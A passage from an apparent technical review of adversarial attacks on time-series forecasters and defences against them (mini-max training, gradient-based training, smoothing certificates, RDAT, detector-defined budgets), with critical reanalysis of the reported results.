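| Electricity, probabilistic | 0.291 | 0.234 | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |
| Taxi, deterministic | 1.214 | 1.045 | 2.561 | 2.553 | 2.542 | 2.237 |
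| Taxi, probabilistic | 1.212 | 1.048 | 2.482 | 2.116 | 2.240 | 1.492 |
| Wiki, deterministic | 0.165 | 0.233 | 0.628 | 0.436 | 0.445 | 0.219 |
| Wiki, probabilistic | 0.175 | 0.238 | 0.846 | 0.514 | 0.275 | 0.291 |

### Where the defence helped and where it failed

The defense succeeds most clearly on Traffic. Under the deterministic attack, the undefended forecaster's error doubles to 0.464, while the defended one's rises only 7%, to 0.197. With two target series on Traffic, a limit of nine lets the attacker change all eight others. The defended error rose more, from 0.245 to 0.382, when Liu and colleagues aimed the same attack at the first hour of series 1. The undefended error rose from 0.273 to 0.648. The first hour of a forecast probably depends more on the latest readings than the last hour does, so a forecaster can't stop relying on those readings without losing accuracy.

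The defended forecaster beats the undefended one in 38 of 40 comparisons across the four datasets, two attacks and five sparsity limits. It beats both noise training and smoothing in 31, and eight of the nine exceptions involve attacks on one or three series. The comparisons are not independent, because they reuse a small number of trained forecasters.

Part of the benefit may come from reduced overfitting rather than resistance to attack. Training on noise cut the error on clean data from 0.165 to 0.087 on Wiki and from 0.228 to 0.157 on Traffic. Gains this large mean the undefended DeepVAR was probably overfitting, so it is a weak baseline and the noise-trained model is a fairer one. Under the deterministic attack on nine series, the mini-max defence still has about half the error of noise training on Traffic and Wiki, but on Electricity and Taxi its error is only 11% and 12% lower.

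On Wiki, the defence raised clean error from 0.165 to 0.233, nearly three times the noise-trained forecaster's clean error. The deterministic attack lowered the defended forecaster's error at every sparsity limit, to as little as 0.147 with three series attacked. This shouldn't happen if the attack works as intended. The reported error is the worse of the halving and doubling attacks, one of which should push the forecast down and the other up. Because the quantile loss is convex, at least one of those moves must leave the loss the same or raise it.

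There are two plausible explanations for the defended forecaster's low error under attack. It trained almost entirely on altered windows, so it may forecast better from them than from clean ones. Or the attacks may have failed to steer it, in which case the low error partly reflects a weak attack. The first explanation would also account for the error on clean windows, and adding clean windows to the training data would test it.

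The defended forecaster had higher error than the undefended one in two cases, both on Electricity under the probabilistic attack. The defence raised wQL from 0.436 to 0.494 with one series attacked, and from 0.725 to 0.808 with three. The defended error fell to 0.527 when the attacker could change five series. But an attacker with a limit of five can always use a perturbation that meets a limit of three, so the defended forecaster's true worst-case error for five or more series is at least 0.808. If that figure replaces the 0.647 reported for nine series, the defence's advantage over the undefended forecaster shrinks from 0.385 to 0.224.

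The drop comes at five series, the same limit Liu and colleagues used in training, so the defence may be specialised to that setting. The attack may instead have failed, because the sparse layer can produce invalid switch probabilities at limits of five and above. That explanation is less convincing because the undefended forecaster's error keeps rising, from 0.914 with five series to 1.032 with nine.

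### Can a wider spread explain the Electricity results?

Under the deterministic attack on nine Electricity series, the defence improves one of the two main scores and worsens the other. It lowers wQL from 0.828 to 0.750, but raises the average percentage error from 101% to 125%. The percentage error depends only on the mean forecast, so the mean got worse even though the predictive distribution scored better, probably because its spread widened.

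This can be checked with a bell-curve forecast. Let the mean miss the outcome by r and let the spread be s, both as fractions of the outcome. If the outcome lies beyond the outermost of the nine quantiles, the averaged wQL is

$$\mathrm{wQL} = r - 0.40\,s .$$

For the undefended forecaster, r = 1.01 and a wQL of 0.828 give a spread s of about 0.46. Widening the spread lowers the loss until s reaches about 1.19r, where the loss is 0.643r, and raises it beyond that point. With r = 1.25, the lowest possible wQL is therefore 0.80.

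A wider spread could therefore more than offset the worse mean, but it could not lower wQL to 0.750. It accounts for at most a third of the reported improvement. The gap is larger with three series attacked, where the percentage error of 74% implies a wQL of at least 0.48, but the reported value is 0.378.

The predictive distribution may also be skewed. A few very high sample paths can pull the mean far from the outcome while the median stays closer. Alternatively, the two scores may weight the windows differently. The percentage error counts a large relative miss equally in every window, whereas a wQL pooled over windows gives little weight to misses in hours of low demand. The noise-trained forecaster's clean results also fall below the bell-curve minimum (0.229 against 0.273), so at least part of the discrepancy isn't specific to the mini-max defence.

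The defence improves both scores under the probabilistic attack. With seven series attacked, it lowers the percentage error from 132% to 84% and wQL from 0.999 to 0.616. On Electricity, the defended mean forecast therefore resists this attack but not the PGD-based one.

### The defence made Informer easier to attack

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues repeated the Traffic experiment on Informer, a transformer network that outputs single values instead of a distribution. They used only the deterministic attack and measured mean squared error. With a 24-hour horizon and nine series attacked, the error was 1.31 without a defence and 2.18 with the mini-max defence, an increase of 66%. The error was 0.83 with noise training and 0.81 with smoothing.

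The mini-max version was also worse at every other sparsity limit, and its error on clean data was 0.064, compared with 0.055. The reported standard deviations with nine series attacked are below 4% of the averages, so random variation is unlikely to explain the difference.

At a horizon of 168 hours, the defence made little difference. It raised the clean error from 0.359 to 0.394. With seven series attacked, the error was 0.866 without the defence and 0.901 with it. With nine attacked, it was 1.214 without the defence and 1.178 with it, and noise training and smoothing did slightly worse than no defence. The attack also had less effect at this horizon. Changing nine series multiplied the undefended error by 3.4, compared with 24 at the short horizon.

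Liu and colleagues offer no explanation for the failure. One hypothesis is that a point forecaster has no spread to widen, so it lacks one source of protection. That could explain why the defence didn't help Informer, but not why it harmed it.

Oscillation during training could explain the harm. In the earlier one-input example, the weight could alternate indefinitely, reaching about 1.20, compared with 0.9 under clean training. If training stopped at that high point, the same perturbation would shift the forecast by a third more than it would with no defence, and the squared shift would be 78% larger. The Informer increase is of similar size, but that may well be a coincidence.

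The generator's perturbations may also have grown too large, since the published method doesn't cap them. Liu and colleagues reused the settings from their DeepVAR experiment on Traffic, and settings that limit the perturbations for one network may not limit them for another. Clipping the generator's output should remove most of the harm if this explanation is right. If the first explanation is right, the forecaster's sensitivity to its inputs should rise and fall between saved checkpoints.

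### How far the tests can be trusted

Liu and colleagues give a standard deviation with many results but do not specify what it covers, which could be variation between test windows, repeated attacks or training runs. For the deterministic attack on nine Electricity series, the results are 0.828 ± 0.402 and 0.750 ± 0.431. If these came from separate sets of independent measurements, each set would need about 230 measurements for the difference to reach two standard errors. Measuring both forecasters on the same windows would reduce that number. The equivalent Wiki results, 0.628 ± 0.118 and 0.219 ± 0.113, differ enough to be convincing with only a few measurements.

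The clean results also suggest that the measurements are noisy. Liu and colleagues report them separately for each attack, although a clean test involves no attack. On Electricity, the mini-max forecaster scores 0.215 in one set and 0.234 in the other, a difference of 9%. The noise-trained forecaster's percentage error is 42% in one and 31% in the other. Different training runs, test windows or random samples could explain these differences. The 9% improvement on Electricity under the deterministic attack is no larger than the difference between the mini-max forecaster's two clean scores.

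The comparison with smoothing also depends on the noise level. Liu and colleagues chose σ = 0.1 after finding that no level was best at every sparsity limit. With σ = 0.3, smoothing had an error of 0.734 under the same nine-series attack, slightly better than the mini-max defence, but its error on clean data rose to 0.305.

A bigger concern is that the probabilistic attack uses the same sparse layer as the defence. A forecaster might learn to resist perturbations of that form and remain vulnerable to others. The results on Electricity and Taxi fit this concern. With nine series attacked, the defence cut error by 37% and 40% under the probabilistic attack, but by only 9% and 13% under the deterministic one. On Traffic and Wiki, the reductions were about the same for both attacks. Even the deterministic attack is not a fully independent test, because it uses the same threat model and false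 targets.

Liu and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the attacks for each defended forecaster, which is the most important missing detail. Suppose the undefended forecaster relies on the second meter and the defended one relies just as heavily on the third. A perturbation computed for the undefended forecaster would alter the second meter's readings and leave the defended forecast unchanged. A new attack would alter the third meter's readings and do as much damage as before. Reusing the old perturbations would therefore make the defence look effective even if it had only moved the weakness to another meter.

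The Informer results weakly suggest that the attacks were recomputed against the defended model, at least in that case. A perturbation made for one forecaster usually does less damage to another, but the attacks did more damage to the defended Informer than to the undefended one. A proper attack on the smoothed forecaster would also have to compute gradients through the averaging over noisy windows, because otherwise smoothing can look more effective than it is.

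The experiments also do not include a forecaster trained on PGD attacks, the standard form of adversarial training. They compare the learned generator with random noise and smoothing, so they cannot show whether it is better than PGD training.

### What the smoothing certificate guarantees

The evidence for the mini-max defence covers only the attacks that Liu and colleagues tried, whereas smoothing has the theoretical guarantee described earlier. The smoothed forecaster's cumulative probabilities can change by at most √d/σ times the perturbation's Euclidean norm, so the guarantee is informative only when that product is below 1.

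For ten electricity meters with readings of 200 and noise with a standard deviation of 20, matching the 10% noise in the experiments, the norm of the perturbation must be below 20/√10, or 6.3. That is enough to change a single reading by 3%, every reading of one series over 96 hours by 0.3%, or every reading of nine series by 0.1%. The attacker in the experiments could change each reading by 100. Changing every reading in one series by that much gives a norm of 980, for which the theorem bounds the change in probability by 155.

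The bound can be made much tighter. The smoothed probability is an average of values between 0 and 1, so it cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the two noise distributions, one centred on the clean window and one on the perturbed window. For Gaussian noise this gives

$$|G-G_\delta| \le 2\Phi\left(\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{2\sigma}\right)-1 ,$$

where G and G_δ are the cumulative probabilities on the clean and perturbed windows, ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean norm of the perturbation and Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. At a norm of 6.3, where the published bound has just reached 1, this one gives 0.13. The number of series no longer appears. The improved bound also confirms the theorem despite a slip in the printed proof, whose last step counts only d noise values when there are d × T.

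Even so, the practical conclusion barely changes. To keep every cumulative probability within 0.1 of its clean value, the norm must be below about 5, which allows a change of roughly 0.26% to each reading of one series. For the full attack on one series, the tighter bound is indistinguishable from 1. The certificate is useful against very small measurement errors, but it provides no meaningful guarantee against attacks of the size in these experiments.

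### Later defences train on gradient attacks

Later tests on power and weather forecasting used gradient attacks instead of a learned generator to create the adversarial training examples. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues (2024) used the gradient-sign attack and the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which is essentially PGD started from the clean input. They attacked a trained network once at five perturbation sizes, added the altered windows to the original data and trained again. This is not an alternating game, because the attacks don't adapt to the new model during training.

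Krishan and colleagues first predicted one household's daily power use from the previous day's data. With inputs scaled from 0 to 1, BIM with a size limit of 0.25 raised the root mean squared error (RMSE) from 0.076 to 0.458. After retraining, the error fell to 0.107 on attacked data and was almost unchanged on clean data, at 0.080. The damage depends heavily on how researchers prepare the data. With a limit of 0.2, BIM raised error by 394% on daily averages. Krishan and colleagues contrast this with the 23% increase that Mode and Hoque reported in 2020 for hourly averages of the same data.

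The second task was to predict how many days a hard disk would last. The strongest BIM attack raised RMSE from 0.072 to 0.361, and retraining reduced the attacked error to 0.013. Clean error also fell to 0.013, less than a fifth of its original value, so much of the improvement must come from a better fit to ordinary data. The retrained network had six times as many training examples, counting the altered copies. A fair control would train on the same number of copies altered with random noise instead.

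Krishan and colleagues do not mention recomputing the test attacks for the retrained network, and their disk results give some reason to doubt that they did. The error under attack stays at 0.013 for every perturbation size from 3 to 11 on a scale of 0 to 255. Recomputed attacks would normally do more damage as the perturbation grew nearly fourfold.

*MorphStrata* (Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) combines gradient-attack training with a moving target defence. The method keeps a pool of transformer forecasters and averages the forecasts of a few chosen at random, so an attacker can't tune a perturbation to one fixed set of parameters. To create the pool, the researchers add random noise to the parameters of copies of one trained transformer and fine-tune each copy on attacked examples. MorphStrata adds the noise to one part of the network, such as the attention layers, whereas an ordinary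 ensemble adds it to all the parameters.

The largest gain is on household appliance data. With a size limit of 0.5, half the full range of the scaled inputs, BIM raises the undefended transformer's RMSE to 3.865. MorphStrata and the ordinary ensemble both have an RMSE of 0.079 under the same attack, so confining the noise to one part of the network adds almost nothing. On electricity load from a single meter, the RMSE under PGD with the same limit is 0.396 for the undefended transformer, 0.217 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.220 for MorphStrata.

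The weather results are less favourable. On temperature records from Jena in Germany, the gradient-sign attack with a limit of 0.5 gives an RMSE of 0.159 for the undefended transformer, 0.072 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.303 for MorphStrata. But this version of the attack adds random noise of up to ±0.5 and then takes a single gradient step of only 0.02, so it mostly tests tolerance of random noise. Under BIM, a more serious test, MorphStrata cuts the error on Jena from 0.434 to 0.141 at the same limit.

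Bhardwaj and colleagues don't compare their pool with a single adversarially trained transformer, so their results can't separate the benefit of pooling from that of training on attacks. They also give no table of clean errors. This matters for the appliance data, where MorphStrata's error under BIM hardly changes as the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The forecasters may be robust, or they may have largely stopped using their inputs, as the best linear forecaster does when the budget is large enough. Comparing them with a constant forecast would help show which is true.

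### Pretrained forecasters

Many newer forecasters are pretrained on large collections of time series, and users apply them to new data without further training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attacked six of these models in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025). Their attacker does not know the outcome and tries to move the forecast away from the model's original prediction. Averaged over several budgets, PGD raised the error of Google's TimesFM to about 28 times its clean level on electricity data, 39 times on weather data and 50 times on solar power data. On the same electricity data, the errors of three other models on which PGD could be run rose by 18% to 31%.

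A model whose error rises only slightly under PGD may still be vulnerable to other attacks. On the Jena weather data, PGD raised TimeMoE's error by only 4%, while a random search that used only the model's outputs raised it by 41%. TimeMoE sends each input through a few of its internal subnetworks, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this disrupts the gradients PGD needs. Any future test of an adversarially trained forecaster should include an attack that doesn't use gradients, since training could also make a model resist PGD without making it robust.

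Zhang and colleagues do not test any defences and leave adversarial training to future work. *SIFT* (2026) adds adversarially altered examples when fine-tuning pretrained time-series models, but mainly to reduce overfitting. Better accuracy on ordinary data would not show that the models can resist attack.

Attack results on one group of forecasters also don't carry over directly to another. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) covers four newer forecasters that are much harder to disrupt under its constraints. On electricity transformer data, PGD raised squared error by 3.1% on average, and the most damaging attack raised it by 6.5%. The single-step gradient-sign attack is usually weaker than PGD, but here it raised error by 4.3%. A defence tested only against PGD in this setting could therefore look better than it is.

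### Replication and use in the field

The papers by Krishan, Bhardwaj, Zhang and their colleagues all cite the work of Liu and colleagues, but none reruns the generator-based defence, so they neither confirm nor contradict its results. They use recorded data and simulated attackers, so they provide no evidence about how a defended forecaster performs in live operation.

*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) studies a related task, using a classifier that helps align crystals in a particle accelerator. Fine-tuning the classifier on PGD examples raised its accuracy under attack by 4.7% to 18.6%, depending on the perturbation size, and its clean accuracy by 0.4%. Fine-tuning a model already trained on clean data worked better than adversarial training from the start. These results support PGD-based training when data are scarce, but the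 test was offline and did not involve forecasting or a learned generator.

Because Liu and colleagues released their code, other researchers can check the original results. A useful replication would train each forecaster several times and compute new attacks on every defended version. It would also include a PGD-trained forecaster, which is needed to judge whether the learned generator is worth using.

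## Experiments on the perturbation budget

Liu and colleagues attacked between one and nine series, but they always trained the generator in their defence with a sparsity limit of five. Their results show how one trained forecaster performs under narrower and wider attacks. They did not test whether a smaller or larger training budget would have produced a better forecaster.

The experiments varied only one training strength, the level of random noise. On Electricity, raising the noise from 10% to 30% increased the noise-trained forecaster's wQL on clean data by 31%, to 0.300, but reduced its error under the deterministic attack on nine series by only 5%, to 0.795. With one series attacked, the error was about 0.295 at both noise levels.

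### What a budget has to specify

A perturbation budget has to specify how far each value may move and in what units, how many series may change, and at how many time steps.

Liu and colleagues let the attacker alter every hour of a chosen series. When a model makes hourly forecasts on a live stream using a 96-hour window, each reading appears in 96 consecutive windows. An attack computed separately for each window might raise the 3 p.m. reading in one and lower it in the next, but someone tampering with the actual record could not do both. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* therefore requires the change to each reading to be the same in every window.

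A limit on perturbation size is easier to judge in physical units. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) caps changes to the temperature readings used in an electricity forecast at 1 or 5 degrees Fahrenheit, and changes within the larger cap produced errors of over 1,200 megawatts. A grid operator can judge whether a thermometer could be wrong by five degrees much more easily than whether a change of 0.5 in a rescaled input is plausible.

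In *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023), the attacker makes input values unavailable, and the system fills each gap with zero or the mean. The budget limits the number of missing values, set at six in training, rather than the size of each change. Adversarial training generally cut error under attack by more than half and worsened percentage error on clean data by 1.0%. Filling gaps with zero makes the attack stronger, and training on that version made the model more robust but increased its error on clean data more.

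Attacks that cap the change to each value also harm some forecasting models more than others. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) scored robustness from 0 to 1, based on how much an attack damaged the forecast and how close it brought the forecast to the attacker's false target. A convolutional network that reads weather maps of Germany scored below 0.10 with ordinary training and above 0.46 with adversarial training. A recurrent network that reads wind-speed series for single wind farms scored above 0.78 under every attack, and adversarial training made little difference to it. A map probably contains many more values than a series, so more small changes can add up.

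### Three conventions on one short series

Suppose a household uses 2, 1, 2, 4, 10 and 5 kilowatt-hours in six successive periods of a day. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3. The table compares a fixed limit of 0.1 on standardised data, 10% proportional noise, and the attack limit of Liu and colleagues, which is half the largest past value.

| Reading | Fixed limit, 0.1 standard deviations | Proportional noise, typical change | Half the largest value |
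|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5 |

The noise column gives the standard deviation of a random change, so individual changes can exceed it. The attack limit is still 5 times that standard deviation at the peak and 50 times at the lowest reading. Liu and colleagues' noise-trained forecasters were therefore attacked with changes far larger than any used in their training.

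The attack limit also permits impossible negative readings. The attacker can turn a reading of 1 into −4, and four of the six readings could fall below zero. The formula takes the largest value from the whole window, including the other series, so if one of the ten customers were a factory with a peak of 100, the household's limit would rise to 50. Standardising each series separately avoids this increase.

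Another weakness of proportional limits is that they depend on where the scale starts. Ten per cent of 20°C is 2°C, but the same temperature is 68°F, and ten per cent of that is 6.8°F, a change of 3.8°C. Proportional limits suit quantities with a true zero, such as electricity use, but they allow almost no change near zero, where a real meter may still have a constant error.

### Fewer perturbed sensors in training

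*Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training* (Liu, Zhang and Liu, 2023) varies the perturbation budget used in training. Its method, RDAT, defends models that forecast traffic from a network of road sensors. The experiments use two Californian datasets, PEMS-BAY (speeds) and PEMS-D4 (vehicle flows), with a reading every five minutes. The model predicts the next hour from the previous hour.

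Perturbing fewer sensors in training gave a more robust forecaster, contrary to what was expected. The training loss was unstable when 80% of the sensors were picked at random at each step. With 10%, the loss was steadier and the forecaster did better under attacks of the same strength. Choosing new sensors at random each time also worked better than always perturbing the best-connected ones.

Liu, Zhang and Liu attribute the trouble with altering 80% of sensors to overfitting. An unstable training loss is weak evidence for that, since overfitting normally appears as a low training loss with a high error on new data. The attack may instead have been too strong. They scaled the data to run from 0 to 1 and allowed changes of up to 0.5, so if speeds ranged from 0 to 80 miles an hour, a sensor's reading could be wrong by 40 miles an hour. With 80% of sensors altered by that much, the forecaster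 has few reliable readings from neighbouring sensors to use. They don't report varying the size limit, so the forecaster might still train well if many sensors were altered by smaller amounts.

### How RDAT picks sensors and limits forgetting

RDAT replaces random selection with a learned policy, a network that reads the recent traffic data and chooses sensors one at a time. Its reward is the forecaster's loss when the policy's chosen sensors are perturbed, minus the loss when an existing heuristic chooses them. The subtraction corrects for the loss falling as the forecaster improves. For example, if the loss falls from 0.9 to 0.5 during training with the policy's sensors and from 0.7 to 0.3 with the heuristic's, the reward stays at 0.2, whereas the raw loss would make the policy look worse.

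The policy learns through REINFORCE, which provides a gradient that the switch weights of Liu and colleagues lack. But to save computation, RDAT calculates the reward by changing the chosen sensors' readings at random, and uses PGD only to train the forecaster. The policy therefore learns where random errors do the most harm, and a coordinated attack may do the most harm elsewhere.

Training has two stages. The first alternates between training the policy and training a forecaster. In the second, the policy is fixed and selects sensors for PGD attacks while the final forecaster trains. The selection still depends on the window but no longer adapts to the forecaster.

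Constantly changing the sensors creates what Liu, Zhang and Liu call the forgetting issue, in which the forecaster loses resistance it learned earlier. Their remedy is self-distillation, where the forecaster from the previous pass through the data acts as a teacher:

$$L = \lVert F(x+\delta)-z\rVert^2 + 0.4\,\lVert F(x+\delta)-F_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2 .$$

If the true speed is 60 and the teacher predicts 53, the loss is lowest at (60 + 0.4 × 53)/1.4 = 58. The new forecaster is therefore trained toward a value between the outcome and the teacher's prediction, which should make training steadier. It is less clear that this preserves resistance to attacks on particular sensors, because the teacher's input is the clean window and its output contains no information about how it responded to earlier attacks.

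### What RDAT achieved

In the main tests, RDAT and the baselines were trained with 10% of sensors perturbed and tested with attacks on 20%. The table gives mean absolute errors, averaged over five runs, for Graph WaveNet, a forecaster that learns the links between sensors. The "heuristic attack" applies PGD to sensors chosen by the heuristic that RDAT uses as its baseline.

| Training | Speed: clean | Speed: random sensors | Speed: heuristic attack | Flow: clean | Flow: random sensors | Flow: heuristic attack |
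|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.78 | 6.42 | 7.82 | 22.4 | 84.8 | 106.2 |
| PGD, random sensors | 1.89 | 2.19 | 2.20 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| Mixup | 1.98 | 2.22 | 2.30 | 24.4 | 27.3 | 29.1 |
| TRADES | 1.82 | 2.36 | 2.94 | 22.2 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| GraphAT | 2.02 | 2.35 | 2.32 | 24.2 | 26.6 | 29.2 |
| PGD, heuristic sensors | 1.94 | 2.19 | 2.23 | 24.7 | 27.8 | 27.5 |
| RDAT | 1.80 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 24.4 | 25.7 | 27.5 |

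Mixup blends pairs of training examples, TRADES balances clean and attacked performance, and GraphAT is adversarial training designed for networks.

Most of the protection comes from ordinary PGD training. On the speed data, training on random sensors cuts the error under the random-sensor attack from 6.42 to 2.19, and RDAT lowers it further to 2.02. RDAT's further reduction is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably real. On the flow data, the corresponding reduction is 0.5 vehicles, less than one standard error, and RDAT's clean error is 9% above the undefended forecaster's.

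Liu, Zhang and Liu also tested attacks on far more sensors than in training (40%, 60%, 80% and 100%), with the same size limit. RDAT had the lowest error throughout. With every sensor attacked, its advantage was 14.0% on speeds and 2.9% on flows.

In the ablations, which remove parts of the method, fixed selection by number of connections did worst. The learned policy beat random selection. Self-distillation lowered the error further and cut the variation between runs by 60% on speeds and 27% on flows, although the paper by mistake attributes these reductions to removing self-distillation.

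Results on two other forecasters, using the flow data, are less encouraging. For ASTGCN, RDAT raised the clean error from 27.3 to 35.0 and left an error of 57.2 under the random-sensor attack. For STGCN, RDAT raised the clean error from 27.9 to 34.3, and its error under the same attack was 41.5, slightly worse than the 39.8 from plain PGD training. Liu, Zhang and Liu suggest that Graph WaveNet can learn to put less weight on vulnerable sensors. If so, a training budget that works well for one forecaster may not suit another.

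### Attacks that look like congestion

Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, argues that RDAT and similar work use the wrong kind of budget. Few attackers could alter the readings of 20% of a city's sensors, and an attacker who controls one sensor can report any speed the hardware allows. A realistic attacker would also target a particular road. If an attack adds 30 miles an hour of error at 3 of 300 sensors, the average error across the network rises by only 0.3 miles an hour, so a forecaster can look robust even when its forecast for one route is useless.

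Zhang's attack replaces the size limit with penalties for unnatural data. One penalty compares each sensor with its neighbours, and another measures abrupt changes over time:

$$R = \sum_t |x_t-2x_{t-1}+x_{t-2}| .$$

A sudden drop such as 60, 60, 30, 60, 60 scores 120, while a gradual slowdown such as 60, 60, 50, 40, 30 scores 10, although it changes more readings. The attack therefore tends to produce perturbations that look like real congestion. It increased the error on targeted roads several-fold, and adversarial training on norm-bounded attacks gave little protection against it.

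Training on the congestion-like attack gave a stronger defence, but a forecaster that learns to discount false congestion also tends to discount real congestion. Zhang improved on this defence in 13 of 15 combinations of forecaster and dataset by adding a detector. It scores how poorly each sensor fits its neighbours and its own recent past, and the forecaster receives the scores as extra inputs. The detector helped most against an attack that neither version had trained on, and it reduced accuracy on clean data very little.

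### Letting an alarm set the budget

A detector can also define the budget. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) lets the attacker make any "stealthy" change, meaning one that doesn't raise the detector's alarm rate. It models the problem as a leader-follower game in which the forecaster commits first. The forecaster is Spacetime, a state-space model that carries a summary of the past forward through largely linear updates.

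The detector compares each arriving reading with the average of the earlier forecasts for that hour. It raises an alarm when a measure of disagreement exceeds a threshold c. Some alarms occur without an attack, and their frequency determines c:

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = P(\text{disagreement} > c \mid \text{no attack}).$$

Suppose hourly forecast errors follow a bell curve and the detector checks their absolute size. One false alarm a week requires a threshold of 2.75 standard deviations, one a month requires 3.20, and one a year requires 3.86. Moving from weekly to yearly false alarms therefore increases the largest error an attacker can cause without triggering an alarm by 40%. Real forecast errors often include more extreme values than a bell curve, which would raise these thresholds further.

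This budget also depends on the forecaster. In the earlier one-input example, robust training raised the standard deviation of clean errors from 0.44 to 0.50, which would loosen the threshold by 14% at the same false-alarm rate. The threshold therefore needs recalculating after training.

A detector may also allow attacks that any size limit would rule out. Anand and Pappas describe perturbations that grow without bound inside the model while leaving the detector's measure almost unchanged. Checking that readings stay within their physical range would stop many of these attacks, so a detector threshold is best combined with a range limit.

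### Reading the detector results

Anand and Pappas forecast one customer's electricity use for 12 hours from the previous 84 hours. They trained a forecaster on clean data and then fine-tuned it on PGD attacks, stopping each attack just before it would set off a detector's alarm. One version used an autoencoder as the detector, with four or five false alarms a month. Another used the norm of the forecast error, with two or three false alarms a year. For comparison, a third version used a conventional limit on the perturbation.

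The table gives each version's errors on 50 windows under its own kind of attack. The last column is a new calculation that subtracts the clean error, then divides by the size of the attack.

| Limit on the attack | Clean error | Attack size | Attacked error | Attacked error ÷ size | Added error ÷ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alarm | 46.4 | 634 | 224.9 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Error-norm alarm | 46.2 | 236 | 107.9 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
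| Conventional limit | 46.4 | 397 | 153.9 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

The claim that training with the autoencoder makes a forecaster about 10% more robust is based on attacked error divided by attack size, which is 0.35 with the autoencoder and 0.39 for the conventional version. The raw attacked error is 46% higher with the autoencoder, because the attacks are larger. Dividing by attack size is a reasonable adjustment, but the attacked error includes about 46 units that would be there with no attack. Dividing this fixed amount by a larger attack size lowers the ratio, which favors the autoencoder version. After the fixed amount is subtracted, the autoencoder version is slightly worse. Clean and attacked errors don't add exactly, so this doesn't prove that the conventional version is better, but it does put the claimed gain in doubt.

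The error-norm result is even less informative about the forecaster. The threshold is 400, and if it applies to the whole 12-hour forecast, as the pseudocode implies, the average hourly error of an undetected attack cannot exceed 400/√12, or 115. The reported 107.9 is close to that limit, so it mostly reflects the choice of threshold. The undefended forecaster has a clean error of 48.2, but Anand and Pappas do not report its error under attack, so these results can't show how much adversarial training helped on this dataset.

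Their second table does compare forecasters before and after fine-tuning, with attacks of equal size and the autoencoder as the detector.

| Dataset | Clean: before | Clean: after | Attacked: before | Attacked: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0127 | 0.0692 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 7.35 | 12.06 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 366.1 | 380.3 | 367.2 |

The attacked error falls on all three datasets, but on river flow the clean error falls by more, so the error added by the attack grows from 1.44 to 2.75. The fine-tuned forecaster is more accurate in both conditions but more sensitive to attack. Anand and Pappas attribute such clean gains to reduced overfitting. On US births, the attack adds only about one unit to an error near 380, so it barely tests robustness. The clearest sign of added robustness is on traffic, where the attacked error is 5% lower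 and the clean error is 6% higher.

The same table includes an attack that needs no access to the model. Because Spacetime is roughly linear, multiplying every reading by 1.2 should raise the forecast by about 20%. An attacker who knows the threshold and can estimate the coming values can choose a factor that just avoids triggering the alarm. With the error-norm detector and no defence, this attack gave errors of 0.261 on traffic, 12.43 on river flow and 922 on births, compared with 0.069, 8.89 and 380 for PGD. PGD, which the forecasters had trained against, was evidently far from the worst stealthy attack.

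The river figures also conflict with the stated threshold of 10. By the same arithmetic, that threshold would allow an average error of only 2.9, less than a third of the forecaster's clean error, so the alarm would sound almost constantly. The threshold may apply to rescaled data.

### How window length and horizon affect sensitivity

Anand and Pappas also calculate how far a perturbation of fixed size can move the forecast when the model is completely linear. The forecast is then a matrix H times the input window. A perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 1 can move it by at most the largest singular value of H, and the corresponding singular vector gives the worst perturbation. With a window of T steps and a horizon of τ,

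$$\frac{\lVert H\rVert_1}{\sqrt{\tau}} \;\le\; \sigma_{\max}(H) \;\le\; \sqrt{T}\,\lVert H\rVert_1 ,$$

where ‖H‖₁ is the largest column sum of absolute values, roughly the greatest total effect of any one reading. For an 84-hour window and a 12-hour horizon the two bounds differ by a factor of 32, so the exact value is much more useful.

Suppose a model's memory is a single number, and a reading's influence changes by a factor a for each hour of its age and by a factor p for each hour of the horizon, so that H has entries pⁱaʲ. If both factors are 0.9, the worst shift is 5.0, and doubling the window barely changes it. If a is 1.05, old readings count for more than recent ones, and the worst shift is 53 for a 42-hour window and 414 for an 84-hour window. If p is 1.05 and a is 0.9, doubling the horizon from 12 to 24 hours raises the worst shift from 10.7 to 22.0. The same budget can therefore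 be mild for one model and severe for another, and a longer window or horizon increases the worst shift for an unstable model.

The experiments on a noisy sine wave agree with the direction of this result, since error under attack rose with both the window and the horizon. But they don't cleanly test the proposed cause. In the window experiment, the part of the model that reads the data had growth factors of 0.87 to 0.93, so older data had less influence. Another part might have been unstable, but the paper doesn't report its growth factor.

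### Budgets that grow during training

Starting with weak attacks and strengthening them might avoid some of the instability at large budgets. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) raises the budget gradually from zero to its target, because training under a large budget is more sensitive to the learning rate. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) notes that earlier methods of this kind had no principled rule for when to strengthen the attacks. In its own method, the attacks get stronger as the network learns to resist weaker ones.

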